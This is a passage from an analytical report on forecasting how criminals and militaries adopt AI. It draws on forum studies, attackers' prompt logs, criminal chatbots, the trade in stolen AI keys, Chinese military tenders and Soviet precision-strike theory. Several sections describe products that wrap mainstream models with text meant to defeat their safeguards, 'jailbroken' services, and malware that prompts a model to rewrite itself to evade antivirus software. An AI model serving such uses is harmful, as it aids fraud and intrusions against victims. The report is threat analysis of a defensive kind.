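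Even a reliable delay would only measure the time between one group's talk and another's. It would not show when either group used AI, since a launderer who mentions ChatGPT may not use it, and others may use it without saying so. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures showing more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with losses above $893 million. Victims can be mistaken about whether a scammer used AI, but the complaints still far outnumber the eight mentions in eight years. Either most of these fraudsters were not on Dread, or those who were saw no reason to discuss their methods there.

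### 2026: the record of use grows

Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes AI as a prominent topic on criminal forums and Telegram channels, with new channels for it appearing continually. By the spring of 2026, members also feared that AI would take away paid criminal work such as writing malware, whereas the worry in Hughes and colleagues' sample had been mainly about legitimate jobs. One member complained that the programs on sale would get worse too, as developers left the coding to AI (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*).

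The change in tone is hard to measure because the 2026 article, by a different team at Sophos, gives examples rather than counts that could be compared with the figures from 2023 and 2024. The article also says that only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their tools for deceiving people, and that some may be exploring the technology without posting about it.

Opinion was still divided after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and combining software flaws to release to the public. Established forum members discussed what such a model could do, but others were unimpressed, and Palmer reports claims that company executives were "overreacting".

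Some of the talk about AI followed attacks. The administrator of one forum posted about an attacker who had used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government networks, and members responded by discussing AI in cyberattacks. Because they were reacting to a past attack, an analyst would have been wrong to count their discussion as a warning of new ones.

Investigators found stronger evidence of criminal use. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a group of prominent cybercriminals who were planning to attack many targets at once through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password skip the second step of a login. Google's researchers were highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model to find the flaw and write the code that exploited it. They had not seen an attacker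 with a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had developed before this case.

They based this judgement on the code itself, which had many explanatory notes, a severity score that the model had made up, and the tidy layout of a textbook. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a type that language models find more easily than conventional scanning tools do. Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began, so the case shows that criminals were ready to use AI in this way, but not that they had yet gained anything from it.

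A case like this is also easy to miss. A more careful criminal would have removed the notes and the invented score, and investigators might then have thought a person wrote the code.

Prompt logs give a more direct view because they record what criminals asked AI to do. AI coding tools leave these logs on the user's computer, and security researchers at Cisco Talos collected many of them from attackers' machines. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, sorts the activity into three kinds: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and searching for software flaws, sometimes for the rewards companies pay for reporting them.

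The attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved. Beginners produced malicious programs that worked but did little and were hard to improve, while experts built sophisticated ones. Forum members had argued since at least 2024 that AI helped people who could already program much more than it helped beginners. The logs support that claim, and they are better evidence than the forum posts because they weren't written for an audience.

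The evidence from forums conflicts with the evidence from attackers' logs on how well safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues found forum members complaining, from late 2024 onwards, that methods for getting round safeguards soon stopped working. Biasini found that most of the attackers in the logs got what they wanted without sophisticated techniques. The logs are more recent and come from coding tools rather than ordinary chatbots, which may explain some of the difference. People also ask for help when they are stuck, so forums are likely to contain more failures than successes. The logs are also biased, because they come only from attackers careless enough to let a security company obtain them.

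The clearest change in the number of attacks was the "marked rise" that the NCSC reported in November 2026. In its assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC had judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws. Google's zero-day fits that forecast, but the autumn attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. They look more like the routine work that forum members had said AI was good for speeding up.

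### Were the sceptics right?

Of the expectations that forum members voiced, several can be compared with what happened later:

| Expectation | Voiced in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better suited to spam and fraud than to malware | 2023–2025 | Right about which came first |
| Criminals will develop small models and run them offline | 2023 | Half right: they use open models, but mostly ones that companies released |
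| "Version 5 or 7" will be full AI | 2023 | Impossible to score without a definition |
| Good malware still requires an expert | 2025 | Right at the time, and skill still mattered greatly in 2026 |
| Companies are overreacting to Mythos | 2026 | Looks wrong, although cheap models did more to cause the autumn rise |
| AI will take work from malware programmers | 2026 | Too early to tell |

Forum members were most accurate when they described what AI could do for them at the time. Their doubts about using AI for malware seem to have been correct for most people on open forums through the end of 2025. Hughes and colleagues reached the same view from random samples, and the prompt logs still showed beginners struggling in August 2026. The general scepticism was out of date for fraud by 2024 at the latest, when the sha zhu pan gangs were already using AI routinely.

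Forum members were much less useful as forecasters of change. In April 2026, five months before the rise in attacks began, they were still arguing about whether the new models mattered. They were discussing AI more than before, but discussion had also surged in 2023, when criminal chatbots first went on sale, and no comparable rise in attacks followed. A forecaster who treated each surge as a warning would have had one false alarm and one success, which are far too few cases to estimate a likelihood ratio.

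The scepticism on the forums also reflected the views of only some of the criminals who mattered. The forums contain many beginners and small-time fraudsters, while the sha zhu pan gangs, Black Basta and the group with the zero-day did their important work elsewhere, so silence on a forum is strong evidence only about its own members.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that ordinary forum members will adopt a certain use of AI within a year. If they are going to adopt it, signs will appear on the forums 90% of the time, and if they are not, misleading signs will appear 20% of the time. If no signs appear, the forecast falls from 50% to 11%, because silence is one-eighth as likely if adoption is coming (10%) as if it is not (80%). For a closed ransomware gang, whose plans would show up on the forums only 30% of the time, the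 same silence has a probability of 70% if adoption is coming and 80% if it is not, so a 50% forecast falls only to 47%.

The trade in stolen ChatGPT accounts was an early sign that did connect the forums with these other groups. In 2023 Sophos saw many of these accounts for sale but found little of interest in them, and it was unclear what a buyer would do with one. By April 2024 Black Basta's leader was handing out logins to the gang, and in November 2026 the NCSC named illegally resold access as one of the causes of the rise in attacks. The trade would have been a weak warning in 2023, since criminals sell stolen accounts for almost every popular service. It would have been more useful to an analyst who could see who was buying the accounts and whether they bought again.

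## Tools for sale, job advertisements and purchases

Selling a tool, hiring a specialist and buying access to a model all take money or effort, so in principle they should predict AI misuse better than forum talk does. The evidence so far is mixed. Some of these acts take much less money or effort than they seem to, and others come after the first attacks.

### From WormGPT to Xanthorox

WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual safeguards, went on sale on criminal forums in mid-2023, and a rival, FraudGPT, followed within weeks. WormGPT's creator closed it that August after press attention, but other sellers took over the name. Two years later, WormGPT was still the best-known brand. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, it accounted for 26% of mentions of criminal AI products in the threads that Dupont and colleagues analysed, FraudGPT for 18%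 and DarkGPT for 16%. Forum members described services that soon disappeared, argued about quality and worried that sellers were recording what they typed. Like Hughes and colleagues, Dupont's team found very little successful use of these purpose-built products.

People did sign up for these services. A breach of one called WormGPT in 2026 exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users, as Pogorelec reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). The leaked records are better evidence of demand than a count of mentions, but they don't show what the customers got for their money, and some of the users were probably researchers and journalists.

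Many of these products are wrappers. They send the customer's request to a mainstream model, along with text meant to defeat its safeguards, and return the answer under another brand. Xanthorox is a well-documented example. Its seller advertised a custom AI that ran on the seller's own machines and could produce malware and phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or money). In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, joined with open-source software. Google then disabled the accounts it had linked to the service.

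The advertised tool relied on Gemini, so its developer could misuse the model only until Google noticed. An analyst who believed the advertisement would have wrongly concluded that criminals could now run their own capable model, outside any AI company's control. A product on sale may therefore be evidence that customers want what it promises, even if nobody can supply it.

Criminals have good reason to wrap existing models, because an effective AI hacking tool is expensive and difficult to build, and still unreliable once built, according to the security company ReliaQuest. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged in November 2025 that the criminal market for AI tools had matured that year, with subscription tiers, free versions that carried advertisements, and tools that covered several stages of an attack. In February 2026, it reported that profit-seeking criminals had made no breakthroughs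 in developing such tools. Both judgements can be true, since sellers can improve their marketing before they improve their tools. The February judgement is also getting old. The group's November 2026 update is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, where "agentic" refers to AI that carries out long tasks with little supervision.

Tools that adversaries build for their own use are better evidence of capacity than tools for sale, because their makers have no customers to impress. In its November 2025 update, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malicious programs with new AI features. It had seen three in real operations and considered two experimental. One of the experimental programs, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code to evade antivirus software. It was unfinished when Google found it in June 2025 and could not yet break into anything.

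Google identified PROMPTFLUX, which was unfinished, in the same month that it identified Russian state hackers using a different program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL relied on a language model to write its commands, and it was the first malware Google had seen do so in a live operation. Finding PROMPTFLUX therefore gave no early warning of the general technique. It may have given some warning that criminals would use it, since the names of PROMPTFLUX's files suggested that its developers wanted money.

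### The share of products that claim to use AI

Benoît Dupont, the criminologist who co-wrote the 2025 forum study, has proposed monitoring forums, markets and Telegram channels to measure what share of the malicious products and services on sale are advertised as using AI. Sellers advertise AI to beat their competitors, so they have little reason to hide it. If the share passed certain thresholds, analysts could be more confident that criminals were moving from experiments to industrial use. Dupont told Help Net Security that "advertising does not mean adoption", but he thinks the share indicates the direction of change.

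Analysts could calculate Dupont's indicator every month from public material. Its main weakness is that sellers can label almost anything "AI". Sophos describes a seller who in April 2026 advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a long-established program for breaking into networks, with a new connection to Anthropic's Claude. Sophos considers this part of a trend in which sellers use AI branding to stand out, even when the AI mainly adds convenience. The indicator would count the update as an AI product, although most of the tool is old.

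The share can also change because of products that have nothing to do with AI. The security company Bitsight studied 16 forums from February to August 2026, and Pogorelec reports that discussion of AI grew by 45% while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, probably in part because of police action and moves to closed channels. If a forum started with 100 posts on each subject and both changed at these rates, it would end with 145 posts about AI and 51 about ransomware, and AI's share of the two would rise from 50% to 74%. If the ransomware posts had stayed at 100, the share would have risen only to 59%. Bitsight measured discussion, but a share of products would have the same problem.

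The share of advertisements that mention AI could eventually level off or fall while use kept growing, because sellers gain little from the label once AI is too common to attract attention. Sundriyal and colleagues found that in the hacking community on Dread, where most of the discussion of AI took place, posts about AI got no more engagement than other posts. They got noticeably more engagement than other posts at the stage of fraud where criminals acquire stolen data, where AI was rarely mentioned.

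The sharpest rise in advertising so far came early in 2026. Halcyon, a company that specialises in ransomware, examined 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five criminal markets. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that it found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools in December and 1,486 in February. February was seven months before the start of the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported, so the jump may have been a real warning. But Halcyon also found that sellers used automated Telegram accounts and offered the same product through several channels at once, so a few sellers could produce hundreds of posts. Counting distinct products, as Dupont suggests, would avoid some of this inflation.

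An analyst could also wait to see which products stay on sale. In an invented example, 100 AI tools go on sale and 20 of them work. Six months later, 12 of the 20 working tools are still on sale, but only 8 of the other 80. Working tools are therefore six times as likely to survive, and a tool that survives has a 60% chance of working, up from 20% when it first went on sale. Waiting gives the analyst much better evidence but six months less warning.

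### Stolen accounts and keys

Much of the trade is in access to ordinary AI models. Some sellers offer stolen accounts, while others offer API keys, codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Muncaster reports that most of the offerings Halcyon found were stolen AI services or "jailbroken" ones, whose safeguards had been bypassed. These were also the cheapest, starting at ten cents for a stolen ChatGPT account.

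At that price, a single purchase is hardly a costly signal. A large supply of stolen accounts doesn't prove that demand is high either. Okta, a company that provides login systems, traces the stolen credentials to malicious programs that collect whatever login data they find on a victim's computer. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports thousands of valid login tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of valid API keys, in one collection of stolen data. Thieves who use these programs get AI logins whether or not they want them, so the supply partly measures how many ordinary people use AI.

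Products that need stolen access to work are stronger evidence of demand. Bitsight found a seller on a restricted forum offering an automated hacking tool that runs on keys stolen from customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the victims pay for the computing. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim that the tool had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Even if those numbers are invented, the tool's design suggests that the seller expected customers to get keys easily and considered mainstream models good enough to build a business on.

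Organised systems for getting access to AI models are even stronger evidence of real demand. In May 2026, Google described criminals and other attackers who obtained anonymous premium access through professional intermediary services and automated account registration. People are unlikely to build and maintain such systems unless they expect to use or sell a lot of access.

Prices could help separate supply from demand. One reseller that Bitsight found charged $0.053 per million input tokens (units of text) for GLM, a Chinese model, compared with an official price of $1.12. A discount of about 95% suggests that access was plentiful or that buyers expected to lose it at any moment, but a single price can't show which. If prices rose while the number of offers stayed the same, growing demand would be the natural explanation, so a forecaster would learn more from a series of prices than from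 a list of offers.

The forum posts Bitsight studied date from before the autumn rise in attacks, which resold access helped to cause, so someone reading the forums could have seen the signal in time. Pogorelec's article on the findings appeared on 16 October, when the rise had already begun. A forecaster who depends on published research loses part of the lead time while researchers collect and write up the data.

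Purchases may become harder to observe because criminals can run open models on rented servers without buying access from anyone. Bitsight found a sharp increase in mentions of these models. Criminals still pay for the servers, but to an outside observer those rentals look like any other customer's.

### What a vacancy shows

A genuine vacancy suggests that the group has money to spend, as well as a plan and a missing skill. Kaspersky, a security company, found that criminal employers paid an average of $2,000 a month to developers and over $5,000 to specialists who take programs apart to study them. Outsiders usually see only the posts, not the payments. In the same study, 55% of job-related posts from 2023 to mid-2025 came from people looking for work and 45% from recruiters. A post by someone offering AI skills isn't evidence of an employer's plans.

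ReliaQuest's *Cybercrime Is Hiring* analyses hundreds of posts from January 2023 to July 2025. Job-related posts on leading forums such as Exploit more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and by July 2025 they had already matched the 2024 total. From the third quarter of 2024, recruiters sought AI experts to automate whole operations. Sophos observed an increase since 1 January 2026 in offers to hire or partner with AI specialists. Several of the recruiters had already filled other criminal jobs, which makes their advertisements more credible. But Sophos gives no counts, and a rise from two advertisements to six would mean much less than one from 200 to 600.

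Most evidence on the lead time of job advertisements concerns skills other than AI. One example is ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to run a malicious command on their own computers. ReliaQuest dates its first use to May 2024 and the first advertisements for ClickFix specialists to March 2025, ten months later. The advertisements came too late to forecast first use, but they look more useful for forecasting spread, because ClickFix activity tripled between March and April 2025. ReliaQuest attributes this increase to the recruitment, but activity had already been growing fast since late 2024, so the recruiters may have been joining a trend.

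Deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice, followed a similar order. In February 2024 criminals used a deepfake of a chief financial officer to steal $25 million from a company. Recruitment posts that mentioned deepfakes appeared from the second quarter of 2024. Most gangs copy methods that have worked for others, so they have little reason to advertise for a skill before they have seen it make money. A group that invents a new method may already have the skill, or may find it privately.

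For AI automation, ReliaQuest gives the example of a ransomware gang called GLOBAL GROUP, which already used a chatbot to negotiate with victims. That suggests a gap of a year or less between the first advertisements and actual use, but ReliaQuest doesn't say whether this gang had advertised. Hiring seems to take little time, since Kaspersky reports that job offers can arrive within 48 hours. Most of the lead time after an advertisement would therefore be the time the new worker needs to build something. This can be much longer for more difficult projects, as it was for the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited scientists well before it made chemical weapons.

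A fall in job advertisements for a skill can mean that the skill has become common. ReliaQuest found that recruitment for attacks on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a company's network, fell by 60% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of attackers offering that skill doubled. ReliaQuest concluded that attackers had become very good at it. If advertisements for AI specialists decline in 2027, a forecaster should check whether more people are offering the skill before concluding that criminals have lost interest.

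### Chinese military tenders

China's military doctrine calls for AI throughout its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and procurement documents show where individual units have begun to request it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders (invitations for companies to bid for work) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers identified the tenders with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves. Their broad definition of AI included robots, virtual reality and systems for collecting data.

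The study concentrates on command, intelligence, communications and cyber operations. It describes tenders for:

- systems that help commanders assess events, plan and choose targets
- sensors and software to find ships, submarines and satellites
- surveillance of individuals, including recognition by face or gait
- deepfakes and other tools for psychological operations
- jamming and protecting communications
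- attacking and defending computer networks

Probasco and colleagues did not count the tenders in each category, because some were too vague and others covered several tasks. A forecaster therefore can't use the study to tell whether interest in, say, cyberattacks was growing faster than interest in surveillance.

Most of the budgets were fairly small, and many tenders required delivery within three to six months. The researchers infer that the PLA was trying out many ideas without expecting each one to succeed. A forecaster can use the deadline as a minimum lead time, but a trial system delivered on time may need much more work before any unit relies on it, and many will never get past the trial stage.

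Contract awards are a stage closer to use than tenders. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years, won by 1,560 different organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Between May and December, the number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. An award is harder to fake than a tender because the military has committed to paying someone. But the notices also leave out secret work, and McFaul and colleagues don't claim that the notices represent all of the PLA's buying.

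A project may even disappear from public view because it succeeded. McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that completes a public contract well can gain access to contracts that the military doesn't advertise. If an analyst sees one small trial and no second order, the project could have failed, or it could have continued under an unadvertised contract.

The PLA has reacted quickly to new commercial models. In March 2025, about two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model, a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports that the system had to work with DeepSeek's models and include "intelligent attack" among its functions. Other tenders were for DeepSeek models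 to translate documents, control groups of unmanned vehicles and support propaganda. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters said in a story carried by BusinessWorld that it could not verify all of the tenders in that study.

Outsiders often have trouble checking such evidence. Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual documents because the documents are sensitive, and say that the tenders are no longer available online. An analyst who doesn't save copies while they are online may be unable to consult them once the outcome is known.

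None of these studies can show whether the systems worked. Probasco and colleagues state that the tenders don't reveal whether the military adopted any of the resulting products, and McFaul and Bresnick give the same caution. Readers can easily mistake a tender for evidence of use. In November 2026, a joint report from two committees of the US House of Representatives, one of them the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), drew on Chinese procurement records. A news article about the report had the headline *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), but the records described in the article show only that the military sought servers able to run AI models, not that it used the models in drills.

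The purpose of a purchase can also be ambiguous. One tender that Probasco and colleagues describe sought AI to test the strength of encryption methods, including one that the Japanese government used until 2013. Such a tool could help protect Chinese networks or read other countries' old messages. Before the Iraq war of 2003, American analysts made a serious mistake when they concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme.

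For cyber operations, the tenders came too late to predict first use. In January 2025, two months before the Anhui unit asked for its cyber range, Google reported that Chinese state hackers were misusing Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that by the end of that year, one Chinese group was using Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. Hackers can open an account with a foreign AI company without a tender. Procurement documents are more useful for systems that a military can't get by opening an account, such as software that controls a group of drones, because those require a contractor, a budget and months of work.

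### Contractors' own documents

Contractors' documents can provide some evidence of what happens between a tender and a working system. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that develops AI for influencing public opinion. The documents described work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, as well as information the company had gathered on members of the US Congress. GoLaxy disputed the researchers' account.

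Leaked company documents mix plans with sales pitches, and a forecaster needs to separate them. A presentation for officials who might buy a system provides little evidence of what it can do, because the company profits if they overestimate it. A staffing plan or a list of faults is more believable, since exaggeration would mislead the company's own workers. A leaked sales pitch is no more reliable than a public one, although people tend to trust a document more when its owner tried to keep it private.

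Comparing a contractor's claims with tenders is useful but limited. The PLA asked for deepfakes and tools for psychological operations, so a company that offers them has a plausible customer. But the company may have read the tenders and written its pitch to match, so the tenders may not be independent support for its claims. Evidence of use is a better check. In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found propagandists from China and other countries using Gemini to write and translate material, but saw no successful automation of their campaigns. Google can't see how other companies use their own models, so this finding doesn't refute GoLaxy's claims, but it is a reason to wait for evidence from real campaigns before accepting them.

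### Ranking the signals

The table lists the signals from hardest to easiest to fake. The lead times are rough judgements based on the cases above, and they are often longer for a use's spread than for its first appearance.

| Signal | Cost of faking | Likely lead time | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract award | High: a commitment to pay | Months, longer for complex systems | Partial: excludes secret work |
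| Salary paid to an AI specialist | High: thousands of dollars a month | Months | Very low: mainly leaks and arrests |
| Tool built for the adversary's own use | Fairly high: skilled work | From none to a few months | Low: investigators must find a copy |
| Repeated purchases of AI access | Moderate: grows with volume | Days to months | Low for most outsiders, higher for sellers and AI companies |
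| Military tender | Moderate: a false one would waste bidders' time | At least three to six months for delivery, but can follow first use | Partial: documents may disappear |
| Contractor's document | Low for a pitch, higher for an internal plan | Unknown without a delivery date | Low: usually needs a leak |
| Criminal job advertisement | Low until someone gets paid | Often negative for first use, perhaps a month or more for spread | High on open forums |
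| Product advertised as using AI | Very low: a change of label | Unreliable | High |

Public studies tend to count advertisements because outsiders can't easily observe most of the criminal signals that are hard to fake. AI companies can see more of these signals, including repeat payments, bulk account registrations and sudden unfamiliar uses of a stolen API key. Google was able to identify the models behind Xanthorox partly because one of them was its own.

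## Military writings as forecasts of technology

A military tender shows what a unit wants to buy within months. Officers and military researchers also write about how technology will change war over decades, and their rivals read this work. The clearest case of a government using such writing to forecast technology began in the 1970s, when American officials studied what Soviet officers expected of precision weapons.

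### What Soviet officers expected

From the mid-1970s, Soviet theorists wrote that war was entering its third great change of the century. They attributed the first to the engines, aircraft and chemical weapons of the First World War, and the second to nuclear weapons and missiles. The third would come from using computers to pass information and orders between sensors that watch a wide area and weapons that guide themselves to a target. They called this combination a reconnaissance-strike complex. An army with one could find a column of tanks far behind the front and destroy it within minutes, without using nuclear weapons.

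The best-known advocate was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977. In May 1984 he wrote in the army newspaper *Red Star* that new technology would make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, and so almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) reports that Soviet writers in the 1980s expected strikes to reach ten times deeper than in the Second World War, and a single shot to destroy its target 60% to 90% of the time, even if the target could move.

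Much of the technology was American. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Assault Breaker, a project that combined an airborne radar with missiles that released guided bomblets. Soviet officers followed it closely. *The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) compares how Russia, the United States and Israel thought about these weapons. Its chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* notes that a Soviet military dictionary defined the reconnaissance-strike complex as a "foreign term", while American specialists regarded it as purely Soviet.

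*Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) explains that Soviet writers often presented their own plans as descriptions of "U.S. doctrine". So when Ogarkov wrote that the Americans were preparing for a long conventional war, American readers had to work out whether he was describing American plans or arguing for what the Soviet Union should do.

Much of this writing was for other officers, and some of it appeared in a classified journal, so it was more candid than the boasts Soviet leaders had made about their missiles to impress foreigners. But the General Staff was asking for a larger budget, which gave it a reason to exaggerate the American threat. According to American sources that Adamsky cites, the Soviets gave the US military far more credit for the Assault Breaker tests than it deserved. Sapolsky, in *Contemporary Military Innovation*, writes that they typically assumed the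 Americans would soon achieve everything Soviet theorists could imagine.

### How the Americans read them

American intelligence had the evidence early. Adamsky's chapter *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that the CIA translated a major Soviet book on the subject in 1974 and wrote a special report on Soviet forecasting methods in 1981. But intelligence analysts predicted only "evolutionary improvements in individual systems", and for almost a decade most of the American defence community saw the new weapons simply as better ways to stop Soviet tanks.

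The Office of Net Assessment disagreed. This small Pentagon office, led by Andrew Marshall, compared the long-term military strengths of the United States and its rivals. It noticed the Soviet writings in the mid to late 1970s, and by 1987 Marshall had concluded that the theorists were right. Around the end of 1990, he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to examine the question in detail.

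Krepinevich circulated his assessment in July 1992, and a research centre later published it as Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*. He concluded that a major change in warfare was probably under way and could take another one or two decades. He compared it to the period between the world wars, when armies learned to use tanks and aircraft together, and suggested that the world had reached the equivalent of the early 1920s. He thought the change would require new ways of organising and fighting as well as new weapons.

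In his foreword to the 2002 publication, Marshall recalls what seemed to be a consensus that "the Russian theorists were right". In the more cautious 1992 text, Krepinevich called the Russian writings thought-provoking but said Americans had to think the matter through before deciding how many of the Russians' premises to accept.

By 1992 a forecaster also had better evidence than Soviet articles, because American aircraft had used guided bombs against Iraq with great success in the Gulf War of early 1991. The Soviet writings would have been most useful in the late 1970s, when few Americans expected a fundamental change. Exceptions included William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, who said in 1978 that precision weapons could revolutionise warfare.

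The Soviet writings gave the Americans a second opinion on how much the technology mattered, from people who expected to fight against it. The writings contained little new about the technology itself, since American engineers were building it. The CIA's analysts knew about the weapons and had read the Soviet opinion, but they gave it too little weight.

### A forecast that affected its own outcome

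Marshall writes in his foreword that the United States was developing the technology while Soviet officers were working out what it would mean. Because the Soviets seemed so worried, his office came to favour more American spending on the systems they feared, to "intensify those concerns".

The Soviet prediction therefore gave the Americans a reason to make it come true. Suppose a country's officers worry about ten weapons that a rival might build. The rival would have built four of them anyway, and it builds three more because it learns the officers are worried about them. The officers will seem to have been right seven times out of ten, although they foresaw only four. An analyst who used that record to judge their next prediction would trust them too much.

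Marshall doesn't say how much spending resulted from his office's advice, and the United States had other reasons to spend the money. A Pentagon research study had argued in 1975 that very accurate conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones in many situations, and DARPA developed Assault Breaker as a result. Such programmes began for other reasons, though Soviet worries may have strengthened the case for them.

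### Scoring the prediction

*The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (Watts 2011, updated in 2013) is the fullest review of which forecasts came true. Watts had worked in Marshall's office, so he was not a neutral judge, but he also reports the views of people who disagreed with Marshall.

| Soviet expectation | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional weapons will become at least ten times as destructive | Roughly right for guided weapons, which were 12 to 20 times as effective per target as unguided ones in 1991 |
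| Armies will find and destroy moving targets almost at once | Late and partial: American forces destroyed virtually none of Iraq's mobile missile launchers in 1991, but later learned to strike individual terrorist leaders |
| Both sides will get these weapons at the same rate | Wrong: the United States still had a near-monopoly on the long-range version in 2013 |
| Weapons based on new physical principles, such as lasers, will arrive in the near future | Too early: American planners were still discussing them as a future possibility in 2009 |

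The change in American bombing was large but slow. About 8% of the more than 230,000 munitions used in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq were guided, compared with about 65% of the fewer than 28,000 used in the 2003 campaign. Both campaigns used roughly 18,000 guided weapons, and the share rose because the number of unguided weapons fell from more than 210,000 to under 10,000. The campaigns had different aims and lengths, so the fall doesn't measure accuracy alone, but it does show that American commanders had come to rely on guided weapons within 19 years of Ogarkov's article.

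Even people who agreed on these facts disagreed about how far the predicted change had progressed. In 2008 Marshall said that, on the scale of the period between the world wars, the American military was still "not at 1930". At a workshop the next year, another participant put it in the early 1960s. Watts attributes the gap to their use of different measures. Marshall's critics counted guided weapons, while Marshall asked whether American forces could fight an opponent that also had them, which they had never had to do. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that conventional warfare had seen no revolution since 1918. Russia and Ukraine have since fought each other with guided missiles and drones, which is closer to the test Marshall had in mind.

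People also remember Ogarkov's prediction because so much of it came true. FitzGerald describes an earlier Soviet school, influential from the mid-1960s, that expected new technology to provide a reliable defence against nuclear attack. By the late 1970s, Soviet leaders had concluded that no such defence was possible. An analyst who trusted Soviet military theory in general would have accepted this mistaken forecast as well as Ogarkov's later, largely correct one.

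### Right about the technology but unable to use it

The Soviet Union rehearsed the new way of fighting in large exercises in the early 1980s, but it never built the weapons in large numbers. Watts notes that the country was as much as a decade behind the United States in computers. Ogarkov wrote in the mid-1980s that the new weapons were not yet available in sufficient quantities. He had quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over the war in Afghanistan and over what to buy, and he lost his post in September 1984, four months after his article in *Red Star*. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, the economy was collapsing and the government was unwilling to pay for such a reform.

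The published writings showed little of this. FitzGerald, who studied them in 1986, found no evidence of a dispute within the Soviet military over new technology. Adamsky later described the rift between Ustinov and Ogarkov as probably the deepest between a defence minister and a chief of staff in Soviet history. He also wrote that Ogarkov's proposals for reform got no support from the Kremlin. Officers can discuss in print what they expect of a technology much more freely than their leaders' reasons for not paying for it.

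The Soviet writings would have been a good guide to future American weapons but a poor guide to Soviet ones. A forecaster therefore needs to score an adversary's beliefs about a technology separately from the adversary's ability to use it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a new weapon will work as a rival's theorists expect, and a 30% chance that the rival could then field it within 15 years. The chance of both is 24%. Reading more of the theorists' articles could make the forecaster certain that the weapon will work, but that would raise the forecast only to 30%. To raise it further, the forecaster would need evidence about factories, budgets, training and politics.

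### When silence is a signal

A rival sometimes reveals a plan when it stops publishing on a subject. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, searched foreign journals for articles on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a nuclear bomb possible. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that researchers in Britain, the United States and Germany had published nothing about it for two years. He wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own project.

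Flyorov was right about the British and the Americans. Germany also had a nuclear project, but it never came close to a bomb, so the silence was better evidence of secrecy than of progress.

The lack of articles on fission in 1942 was informative because physicists had published so much about it before. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) cited many recent papers, most of them foreign, to argue that a nuclear chain reaction was possible.

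The war might also have caused the silence by moving physicists to other work or keeping journals from arriving. The Soviets also reportedly took it as a sign of a bomb project when no Americans responded to a discovery that Flyorov had published in 1940. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books points out that the Americans had another reason not to respond, because Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler the year before.

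How much a silence should change a forecast depends on what else could explain it. Suppose articles on fission would disappear 80% of the time if a country had a secret bomb project, and 20% of the time if the war had merely disrupted research. The silence is then four times as likely with a project as without one, so it raises the forecast probability of a project from 20% to 50%. But if articles on every other branch of physics had disappeared too, disruption would explain the silence almost as well as a bomb project would, and the forecast should hardly change. A forecaster can therefore check whether articles on neighbouring subjects have disappeared too.

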